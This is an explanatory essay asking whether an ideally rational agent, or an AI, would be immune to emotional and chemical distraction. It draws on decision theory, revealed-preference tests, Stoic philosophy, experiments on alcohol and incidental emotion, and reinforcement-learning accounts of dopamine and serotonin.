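# Would an ideally rational agent be free of emotional and chemical distraction?

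## What the claim says and what its terms mean

An ideally rational agent is an imagined decision-maker whose beliefs fit its evidence and whose choices best serve its goals. Philosophers and economists use it as a standard for judging real choices. A popular view holds that such an agent would have no emotions, or would ignore them, and that a good enough artificial intelligence (AI) would be in much the same position because it would have no serotonin, panic or cravings to distract it. Whether that is right depends on decision theory, on what emotions and brain chemicals do when people choose, and on an old philosophical dispute over whether reason can move anyone to act without desire.

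The best-known public statement of the view may have come from a robot. On 7 July 2023 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, presented nine humanoid robots to reporters in Geneva. According to Millard (2023), in *AI robots tell UN conference they could run the world*, one question was whether robots might make better leaders, given how often humans misjudge things. The reply from Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot, was that robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than humans. The transcript in UNifeed's *ITU / Humanoid Robot Presser* (2023) reads, "We don't have the same biases or emotions that can sometimes cloud decision-making".

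According to DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023), a human on the panel objected that all of Sophia's data come from people and must carry some of their biases. (In the Reuters account that The Korea Times (2023) printed, the robot's own creator disagreed.) Sophia's next answer was that humans and AI together could "create an effective synergy", with humans contributing emotional intelligence and creativity. Within minutes, Sophia's output had changed from saying that emotion clouds decisions to saying that it contributes to the best ones. The ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* calls the exchanges spontaneous and unscripted, but even unscripted statements from a robot show only how familiar the idea is, and are not evidence about what the robot lacks or whether the lack helps.

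People also make the claim themselves. Mint's January 2026 column *How do you feel about your next boss being an AI?* describes Tang Yu, an AI system that the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft appointed as a subsidiary's rotating chief executive in 2022. The column credits the idea with removing the human bias that can cloud an executive's judgment. A Czech opinion piece from the same year as the column, Lidovky.cz's *Politici a soudci, na záda vám dýchá umělá inteligence* ("Politicians and judges, artificial intelligence is breathing down your necks"), suggests half playfully that an AI politician would have no passing moods or vanity.

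Others accept that emotions sway people but draw the opposite conclusion. Knight (2015), a neuroscientist speaking to a general audience, cites the influence of emotion in *Why robots will never make decisions like humans* as one reason computers will never match the complexity of human decisions. Durrani (2023), a newspaper reader in Karachi responding to the Geneva event, grants that emotions impair decisions but asks what logic could motivate a soldier to die for his country.

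### The ideal agent and its formula

Sophia's sentence is about robots, while the ideal agent is a theoretical construct. Writers easily confuse the two, and not only in newspapers. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, "the mythical perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics". Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where Parkes worked, said more bluntly in its account of the paper that humans may not always decide rationally, but well-conceived algorithms do.

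An ideal reasoning agent has beliefs that fit its evidence, makes the choices that best serve its goals, and has no limits on time or computation unless stated otherwise. A bounded agent must decide with limited time, memory and computation. Every machine built so far is a bounded agent, so it may lack properties that the ideal agent has by definition.

The usual way to make "best serve its goals" exact is expected utility. For an act *a*,

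EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × u(*s*), summed over the possible outcomes *s*.

P(*s* given *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent does *a*. The utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The ideal reasoning agent calculates the sum for each available act and picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It also lists four standing challenges to the theory, including goods that can't easily be compared and reasonable aversion to risk.

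A small case from the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility itself, shows the formula at work. Someone is setting out on a long walk with a 60% chance of rain and must decide whether to take an umbrella. With the umbrella she stays dry but has to carry it. Without it she is either wet or dry with her hands free. Here are two walkers who face the same weather with different utilities:

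| | Wet | Dry, carrying umbrella | Dry, hands free | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Second walker | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

The first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it. They agree about the probabilities and rank the three outcomes in the same order, differing only in how far apart they value them. If getting wet is worth 0 and staying dry with hands free is worth 1, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.5 to the first walker and about 0.33 to the second. Taking it is the better choice whenever that value is above 0.4, the chance of dry weather.

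Suppose the two walkers are one woman, before and after an irritating phone call that leaves her with less patience for carrying things. According to the formula, she should take the umbrella before the call and leave it behind after, and both choices count as rational. The formula can't be used to tell whether the call distracted her or changed what she wants, because it takes u as given.

The standard method of measuring u doesn't show where an agent's preferences come from either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the odds until she does not care which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale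 from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. That utility is the same whether her ranking comes from having a cousin in Cardiff or from an old fright on an Amsterdam canal boat.

The theory does demand coherence, meaning that an agent's choices could all come from one stable ranking of outcomes. The same entry gives the classic argument for it. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will swap it for B, then swap B for C, and then give up C plus a little money to get A back. She now has what she started with, minus the money, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Coherence is a real constraint, but a minimal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate, and says it lacks the resources to describe an agent's reasons for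 its preferences. The Czech columnist noticed the same gap when, after imagining an AI politician who applies fixed rules with perfect consistency, he asked who would set the rules.

The definition of "utility" can also settle the question without anyone noticing. For Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians, utility measured pleasure or happiness, so an agent that cared only about its own utility and could feel no pleasure would have no basis for choosing one option over another. Contemporary decision theorists usually take utility to measure preference. In this sense, an agent that feels nothing might still have a utility function if it can have preferences.

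### Emotions, desires and goals

Affect is the general word for emotions, moods and feelings of pleasure or displeasure. An emotion is usually about something, as when a man fears a dog. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything, as when he is on edge all afternoon. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or mood, such as the man's dread. Valence is how good or bad a state is, either in how it feels or in how the system that has it treats it. Fear has negative valence and relief has positive valence. Because valence can be defined by how a system treats its states, one can ask about valence in a machine without first deciding whether it feels anything.

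Desire, the term that causes the most trouble, here means a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, whether or not the agent feels it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) dislikes the word "drive" for the goals of AI systems because it suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. People intend to fill out their tax returns and do so, but, as he points out, nobody would normally say that a typical person has a drive to fill one out.

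Even a single emotion has separable parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably be fatal to humanity, use curiosity as their example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the impulse to investigate, the desire for the answer, the pleasure of getting it, and people's approval of curiosity, which extends even to a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. An agent might have some of these without the others.

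Serotonin and dopamine differ in kind from emotions. They are neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond or learn. "Fear made him run" describes a psychological state, while "noradrenaline made him run" describes part of the underlying brain mechanism. A computer lacks these chemicals, but it takes a further argument to show that it has nothing that does the same job.

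The word "rational" is ambiguous too. Instrumental rationality is choosing well among means to whatever goals one has. In an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and whether final goals can be irrational is a separate question. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side and observes only that the man's planning could be flawless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* uses the label "Humean", after David Hume, for the view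 that instrumental rationality is the only practical rationality, which implies that the man has made no mistake.

### The argument and three ways to read it

With the terms in place, the popular claim comes out as a short argument.

1. Chemical and emotional states shape human goals and choices.
2. This shaping is distraction.
3. An ideal reasoning agent has no such states, or is unmoved by them.
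4. So an ideal reasoning agent is immune to emotional and chemical distraction.

A distraction here is an influence on choice that neither the agent's evidence nor its own goals support. How to identify such influences is a separate problem. Premise 2 can mean that emotional influence is always a distraction or that it sometimes is. Sophia's sentence includes "sometimes", which makes the premise easier to believe but also weaker. If emotions impair some decisions and improve others, an agent without them avoids the harm but loses the benefit, and we can't tell from the premises alone whether it makes better decisions overall.

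The conclusion also covers only one source of error. An agent with no emotions but bad data would still make mistakes, as the panel in Geneva objected.

People who assert the claim tend to mean one of three things by it, and each leans on a different part of the argument.

On the definitional reading, immunity to distraction is part of what "ideal" means. The ideal reasoning agent makes the choices that best serve its goals in the light of its evidence, and a distraction is an influence that neither the goals nor the evidence supports. No distraction therefore ever moves the agent to a worse choice, though one could perhaps tip it between two options that are exactly tied. This reading needs only the "unmoved" half of premise 3, which follows from the definition. But it establishes immunity to distraction, whereas the popular claim is about emotion. A fear that tracked real danger and served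 the agent's goals would not be a distraction, so the ideal agent could keep it. Inferring "unemotional" from "undistracted" requires the "always" version of premise 2. Because the claim is true by definition on this reading, it gives no information about any actual machine.

On the chemical reading, a machine is immune because it contains no serotonin. The newsletter essay *Meat vs. Silicon* gives the popular version, in which the hormones cortisol, adrenaline, dopamine and oxytocin "bias, rush, mislead". Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, makes a related but more careful argument that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate, and that intelligence by itself brings no such urge. His argument is about where a goal comes from. A despot without those circuits would lose one of his aims rather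 than pursue the same aims with a clearer head. Pinker also describes motivation in general as a kind of feedback and control, and a machine can have plenty of that.

So the chemical reading needs the "has no such states" half of premise 3 and a strict version of premise 1, in which the chemicals themselves do the shaping and no other mechanism could. If other hardware can do the same work, the absence of serotonin shows very little. Presenting that absence as an advantage also requires premise 2.

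The remaining and most ambitious reading is that an agent could have goals, and pursue them well, without any affect. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this. They imagine a mind that wants 200 different things, adds them up into a score and picks the plan with the highest expected score. When a plan fails, it revises its predictions without feeling pain. It would investigate the unknown "passionlessly", whenever the likely value of the information justified the resources spent, and useless puzzle games would never sidetrack it. Their existing example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players and is, they write, neither happy nor sad. They add that not every AI need work this way, and that language models may come to value some of their useful habits as ends in themselves, as humans did.

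This reading relies on an unlisted premise that an agent can have a utility function with no affect behind it. The formula doesn't establish this premise, because it takes u as given. Stockfish offers only limited support, because its programmers decided what would count as winning. If Durrani is right about the soldier, and logic alone gives nobody a reason to care how things turn out, then removing all affect also removes the agent's goals. Premise 3 would then describe something that can't be distracted because it isn't trying to do anything, rather than an ideal reasoning agent.

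## When an influence on choice counts as a distraction

Premise 2 of the popular argument, that emotional influence on choice is distraction, is far older than computers. The Stoics, a school of philosophy that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held a strong version of it. They thought a passion was a false judgment about what is good or bad, or the impulse that follows from one. A merchant whose ship sinks carrying all his goods is distressed because he believes that something bad has happened to him and that he ought to be upset about it. The Stoics sorted the passions into four families, with appetite and fear directed at the future and delight and distress at the present. They thought a sage, their model of a perfectly rational person, would have none of these passions.

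The Stoic sage would still have feelings. The Stoics allowed him three "good feelings" (*eupatheiai*): wish in place of appetite, caution in place of fear, and joy in place of delight. Unlike the passions, these rest on true judgments of value. Distress has no good counterpart, because the Stoics thought a person's only real evil was his own vice, and the sage has no vices to be distressed about. Even the sage would flinch at a loud noise. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of crossing the sea in a storm with a Stoic philosopher who turned as pale as everyone else on board. When Gellius asked him about it afterwards, the philosopher took out a book in which the Stoic teacher Epictetus explained that a sudden shock can turn anyone pale. The wise man differs only in that he does not go on to agree that something terrible is happening.

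So the Stoics would reject the step from "free of passion" to "free of emotion". Their case against the passions also depends on a demanding theory of value. The merchant's distress is a mistake only if losing a fortune isn't really bad, and the Stoics thought it wasn't because they counted virtue as the only good, though they considered health and money worth preferring. Anyone who thinks a child's death is terrible has no reason to call grief over it a false judgment. Expected utility theory can't settle whether the merchant is mistaken, since he and the sage have different utility functions.

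### Three tests

We can judge whether a panicking man is distracted without first settling what is truly good. Ideas from philosophy and social science supply at least three tests for this.

On the coherence test, an influence is a distraction if it makes a person's choices incoherent, so that no single ranking of her options fits them all. On the belief test, it is a distraction if it pulls her beliefs away from her evidence, as anger and fear can. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, describe earlier experiments in which anger left over from one situation made people more optimistic about unrelated risks, while leftover fear made them more pessimistic. Their explanation is that anger brings a sense of certainty and control, fear brings the opposite, and these outlooks last after the cause has gone.

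Under the disowning test, an influence is a distraction if the person would reject it on reflection. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. He described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. If he gives in, he can say with some justice that the choice was not really his. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction also applies to distraction. The craving distracts only the unwilling addict from what he cares about.

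These tests often agree, but not always. Loewenstein (1996) notes in *Out of Control* that people with phobias typically know that what they fear is harmless, but the fear prevents them from acting on this knowledge. Suppose a woman with a phobia of spiders is always willing to pay up to $50 to have someone else take one out of the bath. Her choices are coherent and her beliefs about spiders are accurate, but she would be delighted to lose the fear, so she fails only the disowning test. A father whose love for his daughter makes him overrate her violin playing has a false belief, yet if someone explained this to him, he might say that he'd rather stay as he is. In that case, he fails the belief test but passes the disowning test.

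The belief test deals with evidence well enough, but an agent's own goals are a problem because the other two tests are rival ways of finding out what they are. Avoiding spiders is plainly one of the woman's goals if we go by what she does, but not if we go by what she would say about it.

### Checking purchases for coherence

Economists have made the coherence test precise enough to apply to a shopper's purchases. Suppose someone shops twice, on days when the prices differ.

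| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| First trip: apples cost 1, loaves cost 2 | 10 (she buys this) | 8 |
| Second trip: apples cost 2, loaves cost 1 | 8 | 10 (she buys this) |

On the first trip she paid 10 for the basket with more bread when the basket with more apples cost 8. If she was buying what she liked best, and if more food is better than less, she must prefer the bread-heavy basket. On the second trip she paid 10 for the apple-heavy basket when the bread-heavy one cost 8. By the same reasoning she must prefer the apple-heavy basket, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

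The general rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Write **p**·**x** for the cost of basket **x** at prices **p**. As *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* sets it out, a basket **x**₁ bought at prices **p**₁ is directly revealed preferred to another basket **x** if

**p**₁·**x**₁ ≥ **p**₁·**x**,

which means that the shopper could have afforded **x** and took **x**₁. If the sign is > rather than ≥, the preference is strict. These preferences can form chains, with one basket preferred to a second and the second to a third. GARP forbids any chain that leads from one basket to another when the shopper has also revealed a strict preference for the other basket over the one at the start. A theorem by the mathematician Sydney Afriat explains why economists care about this. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, then some well-behaved utility function exists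 that the shopper could have been maximising, and if the purchases violate GARP, none does.

Few people satisfy the axiom perfectly over dozens of choices, so researchers measure how badly someone fails. The usual measure, also Afriat's, is the critical cost efficiency index, the largest fraction of each budget that we can count before the contradictions appear. The shopper above scores 0.8, because her two purchases stop contradicting each other if we treat each budget of 10 as a budget of 8. Researchers commonly take this to mean that she wasted up to a fifth of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, doubts this reading and shows that a person with less stable preferences than another can get the more rational-looking score, which makes the index a questionable measure of how distracted people are.

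How many people pass also depends heavily on the choices they face. Hammond and Traub (2012) report in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* that the share of subjects satisfying GARP in past studies ranged from below 10% to almost 100%. If the budgets in an experiment barely overlap, subjects have few opportunities to contradict themselves. Passing also doesn't show that an agent has overcome its passions, since even animals with very simple minds can pass. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, researchers varied how much of two kinds of bacteria a worm got for each swallow, which works like a price. Over seven such budgets, the worms' average choices contained no violations, though the averages hide considerable variation in individual worms.

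Failing the test is also ambiguous, like the walker's change of mind about her umbrella after an irritating phone call. The shopper may be muddled, or she may have had a toothache on the second trip and wanted something softer than crusty bread. In that case, the only mistake is assuming that her ranking stayed the same.

### Overridden judgment or changed preference

Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, compared passion to running. A walker can stop whenever he decides to, but a runner's legs carry him past the point where he wanted to stop. Loewenstein's paper is in effect a modern theory of this loss of control. It deals with hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving, moods and emotions, which he calls visceral factors. Each feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants various things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and also makes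 a person want food more.

Loewenstein gives four reasons not to treat visceral factors such as hunger as changes in taste, though he admits that a theorist could model them that way. Going hungry makes a person worse off even if her consumption stays the same, whereas it is hard to say what being better off with different tastes would mean. Visceral factors rise and fall predictably with circumstances and leave no lasting change in how a person is disposed to behave. They change faster than tastes do. They also depend on different brain mechanisms, since tastes are stored in memory while states such as hunger depend on the chemical regulation of the body.

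His central claim concerns two values that a person can place on the same thing. Let *v* be the value implied by what she does, and *v*_d the value that she herself thinks is in her interest. As a visceral factor *a* gets stronger, the gap between them widens for whatever would relieve it:

*v*(*x*, *a*) − *v*_d(*x*, *a*) increases with *a*.

At low levels the gap is negligible. Someone slightly sleepy leaves work early and goes to bed, which is a sensible response. At a moderate level she sleeps through the alarm, which is why people who expect this put the clock on the far side of the room. At the highest level she falls asleep at the wheel without making any decision. Loewenstein also describes a former heroin addict, Charlie T, who rushed out to find the drug after a long abstinence while knowing it would be a disaster.

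As a visceral factor grows stronger, attention narrows to the things that would satisfy it, to the present, and to oneself. Loewenstein expects a hungry person to be short-sighted when choosing between food now and food later, but no more short-sighted than anyone else about money, so long as the money can't buy food. His account therefore implies that bad decisions should occur mainly in choices related to the visceral factor. It also counts against the "always" version of premise 2, because some visceral influences on choice are useful, such as the mild sleepiness that sends someone home early.

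Hermalin and Isen (2008), in *A model of the effect of affect on economic decision making*, make the decision-maker's current emotional state part of what determines her utility, an approach Loewenstein rejected. As Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparks of Rationality*, Loewenstein holds that emotion can override deliberation and make choices violate the axioms of rational choice, whereas Hermalin and Isen hold that emotion changes what a person prefers, and she then chooses consistently given her new preferences. When Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this contrast on language models, inducing emotion modestly lowered the models' coherence.

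The shopper with a toothache has a utility function u(*x*, *m*) rather than u(*x*), where *x* is the basket and *m* is her state. She ranks the apple-heavy basket higher when she has a toothache and the bread-heavy one higher when she is well.

If we give the shopper a new state every time she buys something, no behaviour could count against the theory, because a single purchase can never violate GARP. We can test the theory only by comparing several choices that someone makes in the same state. If a man's choices over an hour of anger all fit one ranking, even an unusual one, that would support Hermalin and Isen, whereas angry choices that contradict one another more than calm ones do would support Loewenstein.

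Coherence within the state still wouldn't settle everything, because Charlie T could coherently prefer heroin to any amount of money for as long as the craving lasts. His case looks like distraction because of *v*_d, the value that he himself places on the drug. Hermalin and Isen's approach doesn't need this second value. The deeper disagreement between the two accounts is whether a person in such a state has another set of preferences with a better claim to be hers.

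A study that Loewenstein discusses makes it hard to say when an influence on choice counts as a distraction. In 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they would rather avoid it. Most then changed their minds, including women who had given birth before, but only after labour began and they were in pain. Loewenstein takes this as evidence that people give too little weight to pain they are not yet feeling. On that reading, the pain corrected a badly informed choice the women had made while calm, rather than distracting them from a considered plan.

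So the disowning test needs to specify who does the reflecting and when. In a related objection to Frankfurt, the philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, and it isn't clear why it should represent what the whole person wants. The best fix is probably to require that the person reflecting be well informed, including about what the state feels like. A woman who remembered labour vividly and still wanted no anaesthetic could fairly disown a later request for it. But this requirement makes the test much harder to apply, because people are bad at remembering such states. Loewenstein proposes that, over time, they forget how strongly a visceral factor affected them and come to find their past behaviour puzzling.

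### Coherence among drinkers

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, came close to running the experiment this dispute needs, though they tested alcohol rather than an emotion. In a bar, they compared drinkers' blood alcohol with how consistent their choices were. The science writer Nathan E. Science (2014), in *An economist walks into a bar*, adds that the bar was on New York's Lower East Side and that 317 men and women took part. Some chose between combinations of miniature burgers and dumplings, and others between cash lotteries.

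Burghart and colleagues looked for violations of GARP and of the independence axiom, which concerns gambles. If someone prefers $5 for certain to an even chance of $12, she should also prefer a coin toss for the $5 to a coin toss for the even chance of $12, because adding the same coin toss to both options gives her no reason to switch. They found that people whose blood alcohol was far above the legal limit for driving satisfied both axioms about as often as sober people did.

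They then tested attitudes to risk in another experiment. Men's attitudes didn't vary with blood alcohol. Women were more cautious than men at low levels and grew more tolerant of risk as the level rose. The researchers estimated that the difference between the sexes would disappear at nearly twice the driving limit. So among the women, as Hermalin and Isen's view predicts, higher blood alcohol went with a different preference but, as far as the earlier experiments could tell, no loss of coherence.

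People in a bar decide for themselves how much to drink, so women who drink a lot may have been less cautious to begin with. Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, addressed this problem by randomly assigning 82 people to drink either vodka and tonic or plain tonic with enough vodka on the rim of the cup to smell right. The vodka dose was meant to produce a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Everyone then answered 59 questions. Alcohol had no significant effect on maths and logic, risk-taking, overconfidence or choice of snacks. It even improved performance on a test of anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull a person's guesses towards it. The vodka group also cooperated more and gave more money to others.

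This experiment didn't test GARP, so it doesn't directly confirm the bar result. With about 40 people in each group, it could also have missed moderate effects. The finding on generosity looks doubtful, because an earlier experiment that Bregu and colleagues review found that people with more alcohol in their blood donated less. Still, its design is better than the bar study's for establishing cause and effect, and both studies found much less damage to individual decisions than most people would expect.

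Other results suggest effects that a coherence test would miss. In *Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity*, 100 people chose between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. Those with more alcohol in their blood chose the unknown odds more often (p = 0.03), and the men accounted for this pattern. Choices were related to how much people had drunk but not to how much they thought they had drunk, and the correlation between the two amounts was only 0.48. A drinker who underestimates his blood alcohol and decides to drive home may have a stable ranking of car, taxi and night bus. But he has a false belief about his fitness to drive, and he may well disown the decision when sober.

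Researchers have also given GARP tests to people with brain injuries, with less reassuring results. But there is fairly strong evidence that alcohol can change what people choose while leaving their choices consistent. Anyone who calls that change a distraction has to rely on one of the other tests.

### Sadness, disgust and a set of highlighters

Incidental emotions look like the clearest cases of distraction because they carry over into a decision from an unrelated source. In 2004, Lerner and colleagues published the best-known experiment on how these emotions affect prices. They recruited 199 people, mostly students at Carnegie Mellon University, for what they presented as two separate studies. In the first, each person watched a film clip of about four minutes. One group saw a boy's mentor die in *The Champ*, another saw a man use a filthy toilet in *Trainspotting*, and the rest saw fish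 on the Great Barrier Reef. The sad and disgusted groups then wrote about how they would feel in the situation they had watched, while the neutral group wrote about their daily activities.

The second study measured the price people put on a set of highlighter pens. Half the participants already had the set and chose, on each of 28 lines, between keeping it and trading it for an amount of cash from $0.50 to $14. The other half chose between getting the set and getting the same amounts of cash. The experimenters picked one line at random and carried out that choice, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

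In the neutral group, owners wanted $4.80 on average to part with the pens, while people who didn't own them valued them at $3.70. This is the endowment effect, the well-established tendency to ask more for a thing one owns than one would give to get it. Disgust lowered both prices and closed the gap. Sadness lowered the selling price but raised the amount of cash non-owners would turn down for the pens, reversing the endowment effect. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a theory that bad moods make everything look worse can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that disgust makes people want to get rid of things and take nothing in, while sadness makes them want to change their circumstances, whether by selling or by acquiring.

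Sadness clearly lowered selling prices (p < .01), but the evidence that it raised the prices set by people without the pens only just reached the usual threshold (p = .05). Lerner and colleagues mention a second study that replicated their results, but it dealt only with selling prices, so the more surprising finding, that sad people will give up more to acquire something, was supported only by the original experiment. Later researchers have studied this finding under the name "misery is not miserly" and looked for its cause in how sad people think about themselves. Even so, it would be unwise to put much weight on the exact size of the effect for anything more expensive than pens.

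The coherence test implies, strangely, that the toilet scene made people think more clearly. Owners and non-owners faced formally the same choice between highlighters and money, yet calm owners and calm non-owners put different prices on the highlighters. Among disgusted participants, the two prices were statistically indistinguishable, as standard theory would lead us to expect. The belief test is little help either, because people could want the highlighters more or less without having a false belief about them.

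That leaves the disowning test and the question of whose goals these were. If sadness brings a goal of changing one's circumstances, acquiring something new serves that goal, and Hermalin and Isen could describe a sad buyer as getting what she wants. But none of the participants guessed that the researchers were studying whether the film had affected their prices, so they had no chance to endorse or reject its influence. Someone who learned that a death scene had made her give up a few extra dollars for marker pens would probably rather have had the cash, but the researchers didn't report asking participants about this.

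## What serotonin and dopamine do to choice

The standard theory of dopamine treats it as information that an animal needs in order to learn what to do, and the main theories of serotonin give it a function too. If they are right, removing these chemicals would not necessarily leave a person's goals intact and improve her decisions. Someone who learns that a sad film changed what she would give up for a set of pens can decide whether she minds, but hardly anyone finds out what their serotonin was doing when they made a choice. That may be why it is so easy to think that brain chemicals only interfere with decisions.

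### Dopamine as a prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) sets out the classic account of dopamine, drawing on recordings from single neurons in alert monkeys. When a monkey received an unexpected drop of fruit juice, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst. After several days of training in which a light came on before the juice, the neurons fired the burst when the light appeared and stayed at their normal rate when the juice arrived. If the light came on but no juice followed, their firing fell below that rate at the moment the juice was due.

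If the neurons had registered the pleasantness of juice, they would have kept firing for it. Schultz and colleagues argued that dopamine neurons instead signal a prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. They took the mathematics from reinforcement learning, the study in computer science of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. The algorithm they used, temporal difference learning, itself drew on data about how animals learn.

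The algorithm relies on a value function, V, which gives each situation a number for the future reward that the agent can expect from there:

V(now) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An animal can't see its future rewards, so it has to work with an estimate of V and correct the estimate as it goes. The prediction error is

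δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

V(now) is the estimated value of the agent's current situation, V(next) is the estimated value of the next one, and r is the reward the agent gets as it moves between them. A positive δ (delta) means things turned out better than expected.

Suppose the juice is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so we can treat the value of the period before it as roughly 0.

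| Event | r | γV(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before training | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Juice arrives as expected, after training | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive, after training | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

These are the burst, the earlier burst, the lack of response and the dip that the monkeys' neurons produced. The agent also learns from the error. If it corrects its estimate by a tenth of each error, the value of the light goes from 0 to 1 after the first juice, to 1.9 after the second and to 2.71 after the third. The corrections shrink as the value approaches 10, and learning stops once the light fully predicts the juice. This explains an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food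 is no longer a surprise.

An animal that lost this signal wouldn't see its options more clearly. Schultz and colleagues cite experiments in which animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors were slower to learn to press a bar for food. Their account doesn't fully explain even their own recordings, since the neurons also responded briefly to new things that made a monkey turn and look. But a machine that learns by trial and error has to compute something like δ, whatever its hardware.

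The equation takes r as given, much as expected utility theory takes the utility function as given. Schultz and colleagues define reward by the positive value a creature places on something, and note that this value varies with the creature's internal state. Juice presumably matters more to a thirsty monkey. In an engineered system, the designers' aims determine what counts as reward. Dopamine can help an animal learn how to get juice, but the theory doesn't explain why juice matters to the animal.

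### Setting the discount factor

The learner in the example had a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, neither of which it had learned from the juice. In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that neuromodulators set numbers like these in the brain. In his scheme, dopamine carries the prediction error, acetylcholine controls the learning rate, noradrenaline controls how random the choice of action is, and serotonin sets the discount factor, γ.

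A small change in γ can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent can have 10 units of reward now or 20 units in five steps. At γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 20 × 0.9⁵, or about 11.8, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.8, it is worth 20 × 0.8⁵, or about 6.6, so the agent takes the 10. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.87.

If Doya was right, someone with low serotonin might choose the smaller, earlier reward. That may not be a mistake. An agent with a constant discount factor (γ) of 0.8 is impatient but coherent, since it will still prefer the smaller reward if both are postponed by a week. Its impatience may even be justified. If each step brings a 20% chance that the later reward will disappear, an agent that cares equally about all times should still multiply that reward's value by 0.8 for each step of delay.

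An agent can choose badly if its γ changes for no reason. Suppose it turns down the 10 while its γ is 0.9. One step later its γ has dropped to 0.8, and the promised 20, now four steps away, seems worth only 8.2, so it accepts an immediate offer of 9. It could have had 10 a step earlier, which it would consider better at either value of γ. A chemical that controlled γ could therefore distract an animal by drifting. The remedy would be to set γ properly, not to remove the control, because the agent can't compare rewards at different times without giving γ some value, even if that value is 1.

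### What serotonin might signal

*Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) reviews experiments by Doya's group and others that tested the link between serotonin and patience using optogenetics, which lets researchers switch chosen neurons on or off with light. In one task, mice had to hold their noses in a port while they waited for food. They waited longer when the researchers activated serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem. Activation didn't prolong nose-poking when the mice weren't waiting for anything, so it hadn't just made nose-poking more attractive. When animals chose between a sooner and a later reward, switching the neurons off made their choices more impulsive and switching them on made them less impulsive.

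But the extra patience was greatest when food was likely to come and the timing was uncertain, which simple discounting had trouble explaining. Doya and colleagues matched the behavior better by assuming that the stimulation made the mice overestimate the chance that food was coming. If that's right, the mice waited because of a false belief rather than because they cared more about the future, and their waiting would fail the belief test for distraction.

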